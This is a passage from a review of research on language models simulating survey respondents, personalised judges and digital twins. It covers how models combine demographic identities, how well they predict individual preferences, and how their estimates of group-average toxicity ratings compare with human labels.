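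Most tests of simulated groups still use one attribute at a time. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) lists this among its own limitations because such tests may understate the difficulty. A judge that represents Black people and Republicans fairly well may still represent Black Republicans badly if it uses only one of the two attributes.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether models use both. They took questions from 15 rounds of Pew's panel and asked eight models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to distribute 1,000 imaginary people over the answers to each question. The prompt described these people by one, two or three of seven attributes: age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education. They collected 21 million simulated distributions and compared them with the answers real respondents gave, for every combination of attributes that had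 at least 20 respondents.

### How real opinions combine

To say what using both facts would look like, Rennard and Xypolopoulos first measured how each identity shifts opinion. A group's steering vector is the difference between its answers and the whole population's:

$$s_g = p_g - p_{\text{pop}}.$$

In the earlier example about paying bills, the population splits 34, 40 and 26 per cent from most to least worried. People earning $100,000 or more split 12, 43 and 45 per cent, so their steering vector, which is their split minus the population's, is (−0.22, +0.03, +0.19).

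Opinion is additive if a combined group's steering vector is the sum of the separate groups' vectors. Suppose that Hispanic people split 44, 38 and 18 percent on the same question, which gives a vector of (+0.10, −0.02, −0.08). Adding this vector and the high-income vector to the population's answers predicts that Hispanic people with high incomes split 22, 41 and 37 percent.

This simple rule predicted the real survey answers of two-attribute groups with an average error of 0.062 in total variation, compared with 0.238 for GPT-4o-mini, the model the researchers studied most closely. The rule has an advantage because each combined group's members also belong to the two groups used to predict it. When the researchers made the predictions from one half of the respondents and checked them against the other half, the error rose to 0.106, still below the 0.134 by which two random halves of the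 same group differed. A developer who has survey results for each group separately can therefore estimate a combined group's answers quite well without a language model.

Groups defined by several attributes also differ more from the population. After correction for sampling error, the squared distance between a group's answers and the whole population's was 2.5 times as large for groups defined by three attributes as for groups defined by one, so the distance itself was about 60 per cent larger. This increase would be expected if each attribute shifts a group's answers and the shifts add up without cancelling out.

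The theory of intersectionality concerns how people experience discrimination. As Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLM GerryMandering*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw wrote that this experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Additive survey answers do not contradict the theory, because the effects of belonging to each group can add up in average answers to multiple-choice questions even if they do not add up in how people are treated.

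The effects of a rater's race and gender on their ratings of text may not simply add together. If they did, the gap between women's and men's ratings would be the same in every racial group. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed how people rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Race and gender made little clear difference separately, but Asian women reported fewer safety problems than Asian men, while White and South Asian women reported more than the men in their groups.

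### Testing whether models add identities

A model can misjudge how a group's answers differ from the average even when the group is defined by a single identity. GPT-4o-mini shifted high earners' answers on bills in roughly the right direction but 2.5 times too far. On worry about jobs, it gave Hispanic people exactly the same answers as the average American, although their real answers differed by 0.23 in total variation.

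Rennard and Xypolopoulos used these errors as tracers. The bias vector of a group is the difference between the simulated and the real answers,

$$e_g = \hat{p}_g - p_g.$$

If a model uses both identities, its bias for the combined group should point in the direction of the summed errors, $e_A + e_B$. If it uses only one, the bias should resemble that identity's error alone.

Suppose the model predicts 2, 43 and 55 per cent for high earners on the bills question, a bias of (−0.10, 0, +0.10), and its bias for Hispanic people is (0, +0.10, −0.10). The two biases sum to (−0.10, +0.10, 0). Suppose also that its bias for Hispanic people with high incomes is (−0.09, +0.01, +0.08). The researchers measured resemblance with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The bias for Hispanic people with high incomes has a similarity of 0.99 with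 the bias for high earners and 0.59 with the sum, so it is closer to the bias for high earners.

For every pair and question, the researchers compared the better of the two single identities with the sum. The single identity did better in 78.4 per cent of comparisons for GPT-4o-mini and in between 75 and 81 per cent for every model. The figure was 79.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 77.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, though the researchers ran these two on only two of the 15 survey rounds.

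The raw win rate is hard to interpret, because the single identities get two chances to win and the sum gets one. When the two errors point in similar directions, random variation between runs can also decide the result. The researchers therefore built artificial cases in which they knew the truth. They added GPT-4o-mini's real single-identity errors together, mixed in the variation they had measured between repeated runs, and held the same contest. One identity won 40.3 per cent of the time even though the truth was the sum. When they built the cases from one identity's error alone, it won 84.3 per cent of the time. On a scale where these two results are 0 and 1, the observed rate is

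$$\frac{78.4 - 40.3}{84.3 - 40.3} \approx 0.87.$$

The index ranges from 0.83 to 0.95 when each model's own variation between runs is taken into account. Rennard and Xypolopoulos call this result collapse. With three attributes, the full sum won only 8 to 10 per cent of contests. It would have won 67 per cent if the model were perfectly additive and about 7 per cent if it were fully collapsed.

The test may be flawed because the models also misjudge the average American. That error is part of every bias vector, so $e_A + e_B$ counts it twice. Subtracting it once makes the test fairer to the additive explanation, but the index stays between 0.80 and 0.95.

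The shared error about the average American also weakens another of their findings. They calculated how much weight each identity's error needs to reproduce the combined error, and the two weights typically added up to about 1, which they interpret as a budget of one identity. But the shared error is nearly as large as the combined errors, and a model that added both identities perfectly would contain it only once, so its weights would also total not far above 1. The uneven split between the weights, with the larger typically making up 88 per cent of the total, is more informative.

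Steering vectors give the best comparison between models and people, since they can be calculated for both. Among real groups with at least 100 respondents, the sum won 44.4 per cent of contests, close to the 49.3 per cent that perfectly additive groups would reach with samples of that size. For GPT-4o-mini, the sum won 9.3 per cent on the same groups, although the model's variation between runs would have allowed 29.7 per cent.

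These results show clearly that the models do not add the effects of identities together as real opinion does, but less clearly that they ignore one identity. Rennard and Xypolopoulos use "collapse" for anything from dropping an identity to giving the other much more weight. Their comparison also omits the possibility that a model responds idiosyncratically to a combination. If two errors are equally large and perpendicular on a three-option question, a combined error in a random direction will be closer to one of them than to their sum seven times out of eight. The calibration accounts for differences between runs, but not for idiosyncratic responses that recur in every run.

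### Which identity remains

Collapse would do limited damage if models kept the more important identity. For each pair, Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked whether the identity that best explained the model's error was also the one whose members' real answers differed more from the population's. The two matched in 53 to 58 per cent of cases, only three to seven points above chance.

The models underrepresented race and religion most. Across the five models with full data, they retained race as the identity 9.5 percentage points less often than the survey warranted and religion 5 points less often, but gender 12.5 points more often. Race was underrepresented in all 15 rounds, including one about racial issues. GPT-5.5 had a slightly smaller shortfall for race than older models on the same questions, but Claude Sonnet 5 did not.

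With GPT-4o-mini, Black, Hispanic, Asian, mixed-race, Jewish and atheist identities prevailed 19 to 23 percentage points less often than they should have, and White prevailed 16 points too often. Much of this pattern would appear even if the model chose at random. An identity that should prevail 70 per cent of the time but does so only half the time falls 20 points short, and minority identities usually differ most from the population. But random choice can't explain everything. When the researchers compared only the model's own answers, without using the survey, race prevailed in 39 per cent of its pairings, religion in 35 per cent and age in 63 per cent.

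Instruction tuning does not seem to be the main cause. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, race already fell 10.8 points short in the base model, and tuning changed this by less than a point. Mistral-7B gave similar results. By contrast, personas harmed judgments of offensiveness only in tuned models.

Another study suggests that a model's choice of which facts to rely on is less arbitrary when the persona includes more than demographics. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, described 14,000 real people from 28 European countries to two models, using 31 facts that included 21 personal values. The models relied heavily on whichever value was closest in meaning to the question. When the question was about worry over climate change, caring about nature accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers that the persona could explain. Averaged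 over all 15 questions, country accounted for 32 per cent of the explainable variation in people's answers but only 9 per cent in GPT-5-mini's. A fact with no obvious link to the question may therefore have little effect on a model's answers even when it predicts people's answers well.

### Prompts, accuracy and rare combinations

Rennard and Xypolopoulos tried several ways of getting models to use both identities. When they explicitly told GPT-4o-mini to combine the identities, or to reason step by step, one identity still prevailed in about 79 per cent of contests. The same instructions made the problem worse for Claude Haiku 4.5, raising the rate from 80 per cent to 83 and 86 per cent. Having the models play one person at a time, reading the probabilities they gave each option and rewording the task made little difference. When the researchers reversed the order of the attributes, one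 model retained the same identity in 76 per cent of cases and another in 88 per cent.

Most of these checks covered one or two models and a small part of the data, and none used long interviews or life stories. Training is another option. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* that training on survey answers from some combinations of groups in Singapore improved predictions for other combinations.

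Fixing collapse alone would not make current models more accurate. When the researchers added together GPT-4o-mini's predictions for single identities, the average error rose slightly, from 0.238 to 0.247. The same rule was accurate with real survey results, so the main problem is the model's poor predictions for each identity. Adding attributes to a prompt therefore supplies little useful information. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude from earlier research that adding attributes does not necessarily help, although some studies they cite found that it did.

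Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that rare combinations of groups were no harder to simulate than common ones once they accounted for sample size. They attribute 0.099 of the 0.277 raw error for Republican atheists to the small number of real respondents. A developer therefore can't avoid these errors by simulating only common combinations.

All these results come from multiple-choice questions that Pew asked in English, in the United States, between 2017 and 2021. The prompts did not specify a year, so some of the error may come from real changes in opinion. This matters less for the comparison between single and combined predictions, because an outdated picture of each group would affect both alike.

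### Combined identities in rating tasks

Judges of offensive text seem to use both identities. In tests by Occhipinti and colleagues, naming a Black woman raised tuned judges' average offensiveness rating by 0.104, compared with 0.039 for a woman and 0.080 for a Black person. If the judges used only one of the two identities for each text, the average increase should fall between 0.039 and 0.080. The actual increase was closer to the sum of the two, 0.119.

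Adding the separate shifts for race and gender made the judges less accurate. Black women did rate the comments as more offensive than average, but only by 0.061, the same as Black men. The judges added an exaggerated racial difference to a gender difference that barely existed. On politeness, the combined shifts were smaller and often closer to the average of the two separate shifts than to their sum.

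Rahul and colleagues also found that the effects of a person's identities mostly add up when models rate a description of that person. They had 13 open models rate 10,000 invented Indian people on questionnaires about personality, anxiety and depression. Each person had six attributes, including caste, religion and sexual orientation. On average, only 3.0 per cent of the 738 pairs of identities had a combined effect detectably different from the sum of their separate effects. These were most often pairs of gender identity and sexual orientation. The test is strict, to limit false positives across so many pairs, so it may miss small differences. Rating a person is also a different task from answering as that person.

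Occhipinti and colleagues agree with Rennard and Xypolopoulos that naming two identities does not reliably reproduce the views of people who have both. But the judges of offensiveness came close to adding the effects of the two identities, as the models tested by Rahul and colleagues mostly did, whereas the simulated survey respondents did not. This may be partly because the rating studies average over many texts or imaginary people, so a model's odd responses to particular items cancel out and leave the general effect of each identity. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compare responses separately on each question, so the odd ones don't cancel out.

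Rahul and colleagues also identify a mistake in many audits, which conclude that two identities interact when the combination fares worse than either one alone. Simply adding the two separate effects can produce the same result. Suppose a model rates women three points higher than the reference group on anxiety, and Muslims four points higher on depression. Muslim women then differ from the reference group by five points across the two measures (the square root of 3² + 4²), more than women or Muslims do, without any interaction. Similarly, the loss of agreement for Black women on offensiveness (−0.087) is larger than the loss for Black people (−0.074) or for women (−0.035), but smaller than the sum of those two losses. This is a serious error for a judge meant to represent Black women, but it is not evidence of a bias beyond those the judge already has about each group.

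## Predicting what one person prefers

Each attribute added to a persona narrows the group it describes, but even the members of a very small group disagree. A chatbot that adapts to its users has to please each one individually, so a judge that grades it needs to predict each user's choices, not just match the group's average or response distribution.

### An early test

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, ran what seems to be the first direct test. They gave four models a description of a real person and two possible responses, and asked which one the person would prefer. They then compared the prediction with the person's own answer. The data came from PRISM (people's ratings of chatbot answers), OpinionQA, a set of reactions to distressing news articles, and a set of Reddit posts labelled with personal details about their authors. GPT-4 did best, with these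 results:

| | Accuracy, all cases (%) | Confident cases | Accuracy, confident cases (%) | Accuracy, other cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 73 | 120 of 991 | 90 | 70 |
| OpinionQA | 64 | 480 of 3,015 | 80 | 60 |
| News reactions | 59 | 4 of 506 | 100 | 59 |
| Reddit posts | 95 | 243 of 523 | 94 | 95 |

GPT-4 is right 72.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The Reddit posts raise that average a lot because one option plainly reflects the description and the other doesn't. Without them, the average is 65 per cent.

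Dong and colleagues attribute much of the error to "persona sparsity", which means that a persona may lack the facts needed to predict a preference. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for instance, barely helps in guessing which drinks they like. To test whether people could do better with the same facts, the researchers had three crowd workers judge each of 300 OpinionQA cases and took the majority's guess. The majority was right 63.3 per cent of the time and GPT-4 62.3 per cent. These similar scores fit the idea that the personas contained too little information, although crowd workers may not be especially good at guessing strangers' opinions.

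These models are long obsolete, but newer ones still have trouble. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people rated answers that models had adapted to them, and judged 54.6 per cent to be no better than generic ones. Every model judge gave higher ratings than the people did, and even the best judge's ratings had a rank correlation of only about 0.37 with people's ratings. Judges based on open models also gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned something about the user, but these mentions had little effect on the human ratings.

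*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested judges with much richer information. The judges had to predict whether researchers would like parts of a personalised research report, and they saw the same papers, highlights and other context as the researchers. Four judges did no better than always predicting the more common response. The test was deliberately hard because it paired each output a researcher disliked with a very similar one, in style, that they liked.

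### What a confidence threshold leaves out

To remedy this, Dong and colleagues had the judge rate its confidence from 1 to 100 and relied only on cases it rated at least 80. As the table shows, GPT-4's accuracy then rose to 80 per cent on OpinionQA and 90 per cent on PRISM. Of the 300 cases given to crowd workers, GPT-4 was confident in 48 and right in 38 of those, while the workers were confident in 42 and right in 30. The researchers conclude that the model surpasses people on confident cases, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance, and the two sets of confident cases were not the same.

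The gain required discarding 84 per cent of the OpinionQA cases, 88 per cent of the PRISM cases and nearly all of the news reactions. It also depended on the model. GPT-3.5 was confident about 97 per cent of the OpinionQA cases but no more accurate on them than on the rest, while Cohere's Command R+ was confident about only two.

Dong and colleagues' main results don't show whose cases the confidence threshold removes. They are probably those of people who have disclosed little about themselves and people whose characteristics don't suggest a clear answer, because the judge's confidence depends on how strongly the profile seems to point to one response. When the researchers cut the OpinionQA profiles to three facts, the number of confident cases fell from 480 to 239. When they included only education, it fell to 26.

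The judge can't tell from a profile when a person's preferences differ from what the profile suggests, so it may be confident about that person anyway. GPT-4 was wrong about one person in five on OpinionQA even in the cases where it was confident. A developer who tested a chatbot only on confident cases would mostly cover users whose preferences are easy to guess, and would still misjudge some of them.

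### A person's earlier judgments

If demographic facts reveal too little about a person, a model can use that person's earlier judgments instead. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, compared the two approaches by training Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. The ratings covered five tasks, including rating offensiveness and politeness in POPQUORN. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number that let the model learn each rater's habits.

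On new texts rated by people in the training data, demographics improved the predictions somewhat, and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no difference. For people not in the training data, demographics barely helped.

Orlikowski and colleagues traced this contrast to raters with an unusual combination of attributes. If only one rater was a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, for example, that description identified her just as an ID number would. Demographics did not consistently improve predictions for raters who shared a profile with many others. The safety task had only 104 raters, probably too few to learn how groups differ, but the result was similar for the sentiment task, which had 1,481.

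An ID number is useless for a new user, but a prompt can include some of that user's ratings. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained a model to predict people's ratings from different kinds of information and tested it on people who were not in the training data. They measured the value of each kind of information $R$ by how much it reduced the logarithmic penalty described earlier:

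$$I(R) = \text{penalty without } R - \text{penalty with } R.$$

One study focused on four large datasets, covering political opinions, hate speech, chatbot safety and moral judgments. Examples of a person's own ratings were the most informative for predicting that person's other ratings. "Value profiles", short descriptions of a person's values that another model wrote after reading those examples, were second. The best profiles kept over 70 per cent of the information in the examples. Demographics usually gave a small and statistically insignificant gain. The exception was OpinionQA, where political affiliation was a strong predictor and demographics were more informative than the profiles.

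A value profile has the advantage that users can read and correct it. But the profile here came from ratings on the same task, so its success doesn't show that a general statement of someone's values would work as well.

He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked in *PersonaJudge* what other information about those earlier judgments a judge should be given. They had 32 trained annotators make 4,200 choices between pairs of chatbot responses, half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option. The annotators then watched replays of their own sessions and explained their decisions aloud. The software also recorded what they clicked and how long they spent on each part.

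Four models from 2024 and 2025 were given one to eight of an annotator's choices and predicted that person's choices on other pairs. The table shows accuracy averaged over the models and the numbers of examples.

| Information about the annotator | Harmlessness (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Choices | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Choices and clicks | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Choices and reasons | 50.5 | 53.7 |
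| Choices, clicks and reasons | 46.9 | 51.0 |

Transcripts of the spoken reasons helped most, while the click data made predictions worse. He and colleagues report that the reasons took about five times as long to collect. Accuracy did not improve noticeably after four examples.

The combination they recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet given eight of the annotator's choices with reasons, beat the same model without examples by 9.9 percentage points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. They picked it from 64 combinations, so luck probably accounts for part of the 9.9 points. Some of the benefit clearly came from using the annotator's own examples, because replacing them with other annotators' examples lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness.

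The much simpler method of always predicting the label that an annotator used most often did about as well as PersonaJudge. It was 1.9 points more accurate on harmlessness and 4.2 points less accurate on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison appears to average over all 64 combinations. If so, the recommended combination probably does beat this baseline.

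Annotators who disagreed with the others more often were harder to predict. The correlation between an annotator's rate of disagreement and the judge's accuracy was −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. The judge also tended to be less accurate for annotators who often chose "neutral", and this correlation was strong on helpfulness (−0.89) but weak on harmlessness (−0.27).

When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judge predicted the annotator's label correctly 36 to 37 per cent of the time. The researchers point out that a judge that always predicted the majority's choice would score zero on these cases. But choosing among the three labels at random would score 33 per cent, so the judge had little ability to predict when and how a particular person would dissent. Some of the dissent may have been carelessness or indecision that no judge could predict. To find out how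 much, the researchers would have had to ask the annotators to judge the same pairs again.

### Scoring against a person's own consistency

Researchers who build digital twins often do ask people the same questions twice. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains, they then divide the twin's accuracy by the person's agreement with their own earlier answers:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{twin's agreement with the person}}{\text{person's agreement with themselves on retest}}.$$

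If someone repeats 80 per cent of their answers two weeks later and the twin matches 68 per cent of their answers, the normalised accuracy is 0.85. The adjustment is fair, since nobody should expect a twin to predict a person's slips and changes of mind. But most people give the common answer to many questions, so a twin can score 0.85 without capturing 85 per cent of what makes the person different from others.

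Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose someone answers yes to a question four times out of five. Two of their answers will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). A twin that always predicts yes will be right 80 per cent of the time, so its normalised accuracy will be 1.18 (0.80 divided by 0.68).

The best-known twins come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. The original twins had a normalised accuracy of 85 per cent on General Social Survey questions. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports enough baselines to put such figures in context. The last column below places each method on a scale from 0 (giving the most common answer) to 100 (matching the person's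 own consistency).

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy (%) | Normalised (%) | Progress from common answer to retest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3 | 75 | 0 |
| Demographics | 60.4 | 76 | 5 |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7 | 75 | 2 |
| Survey answers | 69.3 | 87 | 50 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 87 | 50 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 92 | 67 |
| Person's own retest | 79.5 | 100 | 100 |

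Even a frontier model from 2026 used demographics to predict people's answers barely better than it would have by giving everyone the most common answer. Interviews and survey answers helped a great deal. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that closely overlapped with the interview, but they estimate that the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and evidence for the answer to about four in ten more.

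### Twins built from hundreds of answers

Other large tests have been less encouraging. Twin-2K-500, a dataset that Toubia and colleagues published in 2025, contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), digital twins built from it had an average accuracy of 71.7 per cent, or 87.7 per cent of the participants' own retest accuracy, and reproduced about half of the behavioural effects tested.

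*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), another version of the mega-study described earlier, reports 19 new studies run on the same people and their digital twins. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, with error measured as a fraction of the scale. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers rank people on a given question.

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation |
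|---|---|---|
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The hundreds of extra answers improved the ranking of people but had almost no effect on accuracy. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen with an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while twins that also use the extra answers might answer 3 and 5. The second pair puts the two people in the right order, but both pairs miss each person's rating by one point.

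On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers also differed less from those of demographic twins (0.13 on average) than from those of the people themselves (0.25). This fits the label-following that Wang, Shan and Ku found and the exaggerated group differences among Pew's twins. Using GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-4.1 did not improve the overall results.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, added a baseline that earlier studies of these twins lacked, which predicts each person's answer to a question as the average of other people's answers. This baseline was more accurate than the models in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. On Twin-2K-500, it reached 92.6 per cent of retest accuracy and the twins reached 89.0 per cent. A model can therefore have a high normalised score and still predict a person's answers less accurately than other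 people's average answers do. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same weakness in predictions of people's personality scores, where the average error was often low only because the predictions stayed close to what is typical of the population.

To measure what the twins know about individuals, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question from both the person's answer and the twin's. What remains is the person's deviation from the average. Because the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered some questions twice, the researchers could divide the variance of these deviations into three parts:

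- 6.4 per cent reflects a stable tendency to give higher or lower answers in general.
- 54.8 per cent is stable but specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do and coriander less.
- 38.8 per cent changes from one occasion to the next, so no twin could be expected to predict it.

The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent, so much of what the twins missed was predictable in principle. The twins did use some personal information. When the researchers swapped the twins among participants in Peng and colleagues' data, the share of the variation in deviations that the twins explained fell from 4.4 per cent to almost nothing.

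In Peng and colleagues' data, fine-tuning on people's answers made the predictions worse. Their typical spread rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, but they recovered less than half as much of the question-specific part as before.

### Why the results differ

Park and colleagues' twins predicted people's answers clearly better than the most common answer did, while those that Ahn and colleagues examined did worse than the average answer. The newer model may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it, because Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, reached 69.0 per cent in Park and colleagues' test, not far below Opus 5.5, with the same interviews and survey answers and no extra training.

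How closely the personal information relates to the question seems to matter more. On ten questions about support for policies, the question-specific differences that Ahn and colleagues' twins recovered accounted for 13.4 per cent of the variance in deviations, compared with 0.4 per cent on 29 questions about other things. People's stable differences were about equally large in both sets. Park and colleagues found a similar limit in economic games played for real money. Twins with interviews and survey answers had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for demographic twins and 0.28 for predicting the average choice. The same model, given the same two-hour interviews, was much better at predicting people's opinions than at predicting how they would share money.

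Recent judgments on the same kind of text are therefore a better basis for a personalised judge than a long general profile. But the twins also don't use some of the relevant information. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple regression on the same personal records and on other participants' answers to the question. It explained 15.4 per cent of the variation in deviations on Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.3 per cent for the twins.

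Richer information can also change who gets the least accurate twin. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In Park and colleagues' test, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 percentage points for twins given demographic information and 2.7 for twins given interviews and survey answers. The groups also differed by 3.5 points in how consistently they repeated their own answers when retested, so a gap in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model represents one group less faithfully than another.

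## When a model estimates a group's average better than people do

Predicting one person's choice is hard, but some tasks need only a group's average. A moderator deciding which of several thousand comments to review first may want to know what share of women would find each one toxic, but not which women. Models can estimate such averages better than people can, including people who belong to the group. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin and colleagues make the most detailed case for this. They object that researchers tend to treat human ratings as the truth and the model as a cheap substitute, when a few ratings are only an estimate of what the group thinks.

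For a comment $x$ and a group $g$, they define the target as the average judgment of all the group's members,

$$f^*(x,g) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim g}\,[Y_h(x)],$$

where $Y_h(x)$ is 1 if member $h$ finds the comment toxic and 0 if not. The average is therefore the share of the group that finds it toxic. A developer can estimate this share from direct labels, by asking some members for their own opinion, or from guesses, by asking a person or a model what percentage of the group would call the comment toxic.

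### Three sources of error

Suppose a developer averages $k$ estimates of the same kind. Each one misses the true share by a systematic bias $\mu$ plus a random error with variance $V$, and the random errors of any two estimates have a correlation of $\gamma$. The expected squared error of the average is then

$$\text{error} = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}.$$

Only the last term shrinks as the developer collects more estimates. Averaging can't remove the bias or the mistakes that estimators share, such as a misreading common to people of the same background. These shared mistakes produce the floor $\gamma V$.

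Direct labels from a random sample of the group have no bias and no shared error, but they vary a lot. If a share $p$ of the group finds the comment toxic, one label has a variance of $p(1-p)$. For an evenly split group this is 0.25, because an estimate from a single label is either 0 or 100 per cent when the true share is 50.

If a model puts the share at 70 per cent every time, its bias is 0.2 and its variance is almost zero, so its squared error is 0.04. The table compares this model with direct labels and with invented human guessers who have the same bias, a variance of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.2.

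| Estimates averaged | Direct labels | Human guesses | Model estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.057 | 0.040 |
| 7 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.051 | 0.040 |

The model's estimate is slightly more accurate than one from six members of the group, but less accurate than one from seven. Running the model 50 times doesn't improve its estimate, because it gives the same wrong answer each time.

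In general, a model with no variance estimates a group's average as accurately as $p(1-p)/\mu^2$ direct labels would, where $p$ is the share of the group that finds the comment toxic and $\mu$ is the model's bias. Here the group is evenly split and the model misses by 20 points, so the number is 6.25. Halving the bias would raise it to 25. The number also depends on the group. If 90 per cent found the comment toxic, a model that missed by the same 20 points would match only about two labels, because a few labels are enough to estimate the average when people nearly all agree.

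*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) uses a different method to derive a similar measure for surveys, the largest number of simulated answers that still gives a statistically valid confidence interval. It shows that this number is inversely proportional to the chi-squared divergence between the real and simulated answers. For a yes-or-no question, one form of that divergence is $\mu^2/(p(1-p))$, so its inverse is the number of labels just calculated.

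### Tests on toxic comments

The toxicity data come mainly from Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*. They selected 120 social media comments, half attacking women and half attacking men, with equal numbers at low, medium and high levels of predicted toxicity. At least 50 women and 50 men labelled each comment, and the study took the share of each group who called it toxic or very toxic as that group's true answer. Another 258 people guessed those shares.

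The human guesses varied less than direct labels but had much more bias. When both cost the same, direct labels were more accurate at every budget. Outsiders' guesses were more accurate only when labels from group members were expensive and the budget was small, such as when it covered either one label from a woman or ten guesses from men. Outsiders guessed better when they estimated both groups' answers together.

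Amin and colleagues gave the guessing task to language models, which saw no labels, and extended it to non-binary people, who supplied about 15 direct labels per comment. In the main comparison, a single estimate from any of three GPT models was more accurate than a single person's guess about women, men or non-binary people. The models' estimates had both less bias and less variance. For women's judgments, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct labels.

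This result reflects the small samples as much as the models. If three quarters of a group finds a comment toxic, the average of three to five labels typically misses the group's real average by 19 to 25 percentage points, and many datasets have no more labels than that. In Occhipinti and colleagues' data, for example, a model's estimate for a single text could easily be closer to a group's real average than the few recorded ratings are.

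People were also less accurate about groups they didn't belong to, especially when women guessed men's judgments. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was about equally accurate for both sexes. Amin and colleagues explain the difference by splitting bias into two parts, a wrong picture of who is in the group and a mistake in turning that picture into a number. If each part lowers the estimate by 0.1, the squared error is 0.04, compared with 0.01 for either part alone. Outsiders' two mistakes may tend to push the estimate in the same direction because both come from their own social circle, whereas a model's mistakes come from different stages of its training.

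The explanation is plausible but largely untested, since nobody can observe the two parts separately. Outsiders may simply know less. The closest thing to a test compared models before and after instruction tuning. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, tuning cut the variance from 0.033 to 0.001 but raised the average bias from about one percentage point to ten. The consistency that makes a tuned model look good against one or two people therefore came with a larger bias, which repeated sampling can't fix.

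The advantage over people also depends on the model and the prompt. Some models were worse than the human guessers, and a mid-sized model from one family could beat a larger one from another. Adding definitions of toxicity to the prompt generally helped the open GPT models, but GPT-5.1 became less accurate when the prompt included three example comments with the group's real answers.

### When reasoning makes the estimate worse

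Letting a model reason before it answered did not reliably help, and it made some models much worse. Amin and colleagues read the written reasoning of several Qwen3 and GPT-5.4 models about non-binary people's judgments. The models often switched from estimating how many people would call a comment toxic to judging whether it met the definition, which the researchers call "criterion drift". For example, Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target of a comment saying that men are trash, and predicted that 42 per cent of them would find it toxic, when the actual figure was 89 per cent.

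Reasoning lowered these models' estimates, so whether it improved accuracy depended on how high they were to begin with. Non-binary raters found the comments toxic 63 per cent of the time on average. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B estimated 79 per cent, and reasoning made it more accurate. Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano were already slightly too low, at 61 and 59 per cent, and reasoning made them less accurate. Reading a selection of reasoning traces can't establish why the estimates fell. Still, the results show that a setting that helps with mathematics may not help here.

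### Everyday norms

Models also do well at estimating what people think of ordinary behaviour. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used ratings of 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, from 555 Americans who each rated 50. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings were closer to the real averages than any individual participant's ratings were. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than between 96 and 99.5 per cent of participants, depending on how the researchers rounded the estimates.

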